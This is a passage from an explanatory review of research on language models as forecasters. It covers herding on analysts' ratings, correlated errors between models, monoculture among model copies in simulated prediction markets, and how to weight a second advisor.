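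Hu and Zhao also checked whether following the analysts helped. They classified each stock by its later return, with about 30% bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. The analysts' ratings matched this classification 33% of the time, partly because 72% of the ratings were bullish. Nearly all the models scored about the same as the analysts when they could see the rating. Without it, GPT-5's score rose from 33.0% to 33.6%, while Gemma 7B's fell from 32.9% to 26.7%.

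The rating helped some weaker models and made almost no difference to the stronger ones. But all the accuracy scores are low, and a model that called every stock neutral would have been right 40% of the time. Accuracy here is therefore weak evidence of whether a model was wise to trust the analyst.

Removing every sentence with strongly subjective words raised most models' accuracy by a few points, with Qwen3-8B reaching 36.5%. Hu and Zhao also trained three open models to prefer reasoning that correctly predicted the stock's performance over reasoning that followed the analyst. They report that this reduced herding and improved accuracy.

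### Incentive, deference or habit

A model could repeat a planted rating for any of several reasons. It could be herding because its training rewarded closeness to the consensus. It could be deferring sensibly to someone who probably knows more, since an analyst who is bearish on a stock after a positive report may have seen something the report leaves out. Or it could have learned to treat statements in its prompt as true because most such statements in training were true.

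Neither Hu and Zhao nor Wang and colleagues rewarded the models for agreeing with analysts, so incentives within the experiments don't explain the results. Earlier preference training may have rewarded agreement with the user, which is different from agreement with an analyst quoted in a document. Levy's models had an incentive to match the market price, but they normally couldn't see it and had to infer it. None of these studies combined a visible consensus, a reward for staying close to it, and a comparison group.

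An experiment could separate the three explanations by training copies of one model on the same forecasting questions, always with a consensus in view. The copies would differ in their reward and in how good the consensus was:

| Copy | Reward during training | Consensus during training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy against the outcome | Usually informative |
| B | Accuracy against the outcome | Random numbers |
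| C | Closeness to the consensus | Random numbers |

All three copies would then answer new questions, some with an informative consensus and some with a random one, and the researcher would tell them in the prompt which kind it was. The researcher would also record each copy's forecast without any consensus, to measure how far the consensus moved it. If a forecast goes from 70% to 62% when a consensus of 60% appears, the consensus has a weight of 0.8. The researcher would then use the outcomes to estimate what weight would have made the forecasts most accurate.

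Copy A would be deferring sensibly if it moved toward the informative consensus by about the right amount and ignored the random one. If it also followed the random consensus, while copy B ignored it, copy A would have picked up the habit from training in which the consensus was usually helpful. Copies B and C differ only in their reward, so if C followed the random consensus and B did not, the reward would be the cause.

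There is evidence for both deference and habit as explanations for herding. The models that Afifi and colleagues tested became more accurate when they moved toward the market price, which is consistent with sensible deference. Soubki and colleagues trained arithmetic models with hints that were right at least half the time, and the models then followed almost every wrong hint, which resembles habit. Hu and Zhao could have learned more from their planted ratings by also telling the models where each rating came from. If a model still followed a rating after being told it was randomly drawn, deference would be a hard explanation to defend.

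### How much a second opinion adds

People often consult a second advisor to catch the first one's mistakes. This works less well if both make the same mistakes. Suppose the right answer to a question is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and each of two advisors is correct 80% of the time in either case. The table shows how likely they are to be right when they agree.

| Correlation between their errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
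|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

As the correlation rises, the advisors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. A user who hears the same answer from both will still feel reassured.

The usual way to measure this for larger groups is the effective number of independent advisors. If *N* equally accurate advisors have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

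*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent advisors. With ρ at 0.77, two advisors are worth 1.13 and three are worth 1.18. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.77, or 1.3.

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on forecasting 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, even though each model came from a different company. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro concludes that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, but the formula gives that result for an unlimited number of models.

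But 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster has a large error in the same direction, even one who reported the true probability. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and two forecasters each report 50% plus an independent mistake with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because nearly all of each error comes from chance in the outcome. By the formula, the pair is equivalent to 1.02 forecasters, but averaging their forecasts improves the expected Brier score from 0.260 to 0.255. Since the best possible score is 0.250, the second forecast removes half the avoidable error.

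Spiro compares the models with human crowds, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. That comparison is fair only if researchers calculate both figures the same way on similar questions. The three models answered from the question and its background text, without searching for news, so some of their shared error comes from missing the same information. Models that search different sources might agree less.

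### Copies of one model in a simulated market

Questions with fixed answers remove the problem of luck. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and offered one true and one false answer to each. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B took turns betting on the answers, carrying their money over from one question to the next. An automated market maker raised the price of an answer as the copies bought it.

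The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy working alone. Markets with 5 to 40 copies did about equally well.

Most of the correlation between the bettors' errors did not depend on the market, where they saw the current price before each trade and could have been following one another. When Begin and colleagues ran copies of the same model separately, the copies' errors still had a correlation of 0.59. The copies agreed mainly because they had the same parameters, which is closer to the "spurious herding" of investors who react to the same news.

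To see where the uniformity comes from, Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
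| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

A third pair of models showed a larger rise, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the version before preference training was barely better than guessing, so its errors were mostly random.

The comparison is good evidence that preference training makes a model's answers more uniform, but not that it makes the model a worse advisor. A model that always gives its best answer will repeat its mistakes, so consistency alone raises the correlation. The larger Tulu model also became ten percentage points more accurate. The users who lose out are those who ask a model the same question repeatedly and treat each answer as new evidence.

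Errors were less correlated between models from different developers than between copies of one model. Across four model families, the correlation was about 0.40, so by the formula ten such forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking copies of Llama to play different roles, such as a skeptic or a domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. More random sampling also made the answers less alike, but accuracy fell to 62% at the highest setting.

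### Choosing the second advisor

A less accurate second advisor may be the better choice if it shares fewer of the first advisor's errors. Suppose the first advisor's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10. If the second advisor is equally accurate and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, averaging the two forecasts reduces the standard deviation to 9.5. If the second advisor's errors instead have a standard deviation of 12 and a correlation of 0.2 with the first's, averaging reduces it to 8.5.

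In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) trained a statistical model to find the best weights for combining forecasts by 15 language models. The training set was 160 resolved questions from the prediction market Manifold, and the test set was 94 questions that resolved after all the language models' training data ended. The size of a language model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 received negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

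The weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.250. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts, and can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, scored 0.243. Much of the improvement over the simple average may therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme, and only a small part from the models' different mistakes.

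A client can use a market price as a second opinion alongside a model's forecast, provided that the model has not already used the price. Suppose the price is typically 10 percentage points from the true probability and the model's independent forecast is typically 20 points away. Averaging the two, with a weight of one fifth on the model, reduces the typical error from 10 points to 8.9. If the model has seen the price and moved most of the way toward it, a client who averages the two counts the price twice.

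The price also loses some of its value as a check if traders get their forecasts from the same models. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but after accounting for movement toward the eventual outcome, the remaining shift was small and statistically insignificant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from late 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when few forecasters could have come to rely on language models.
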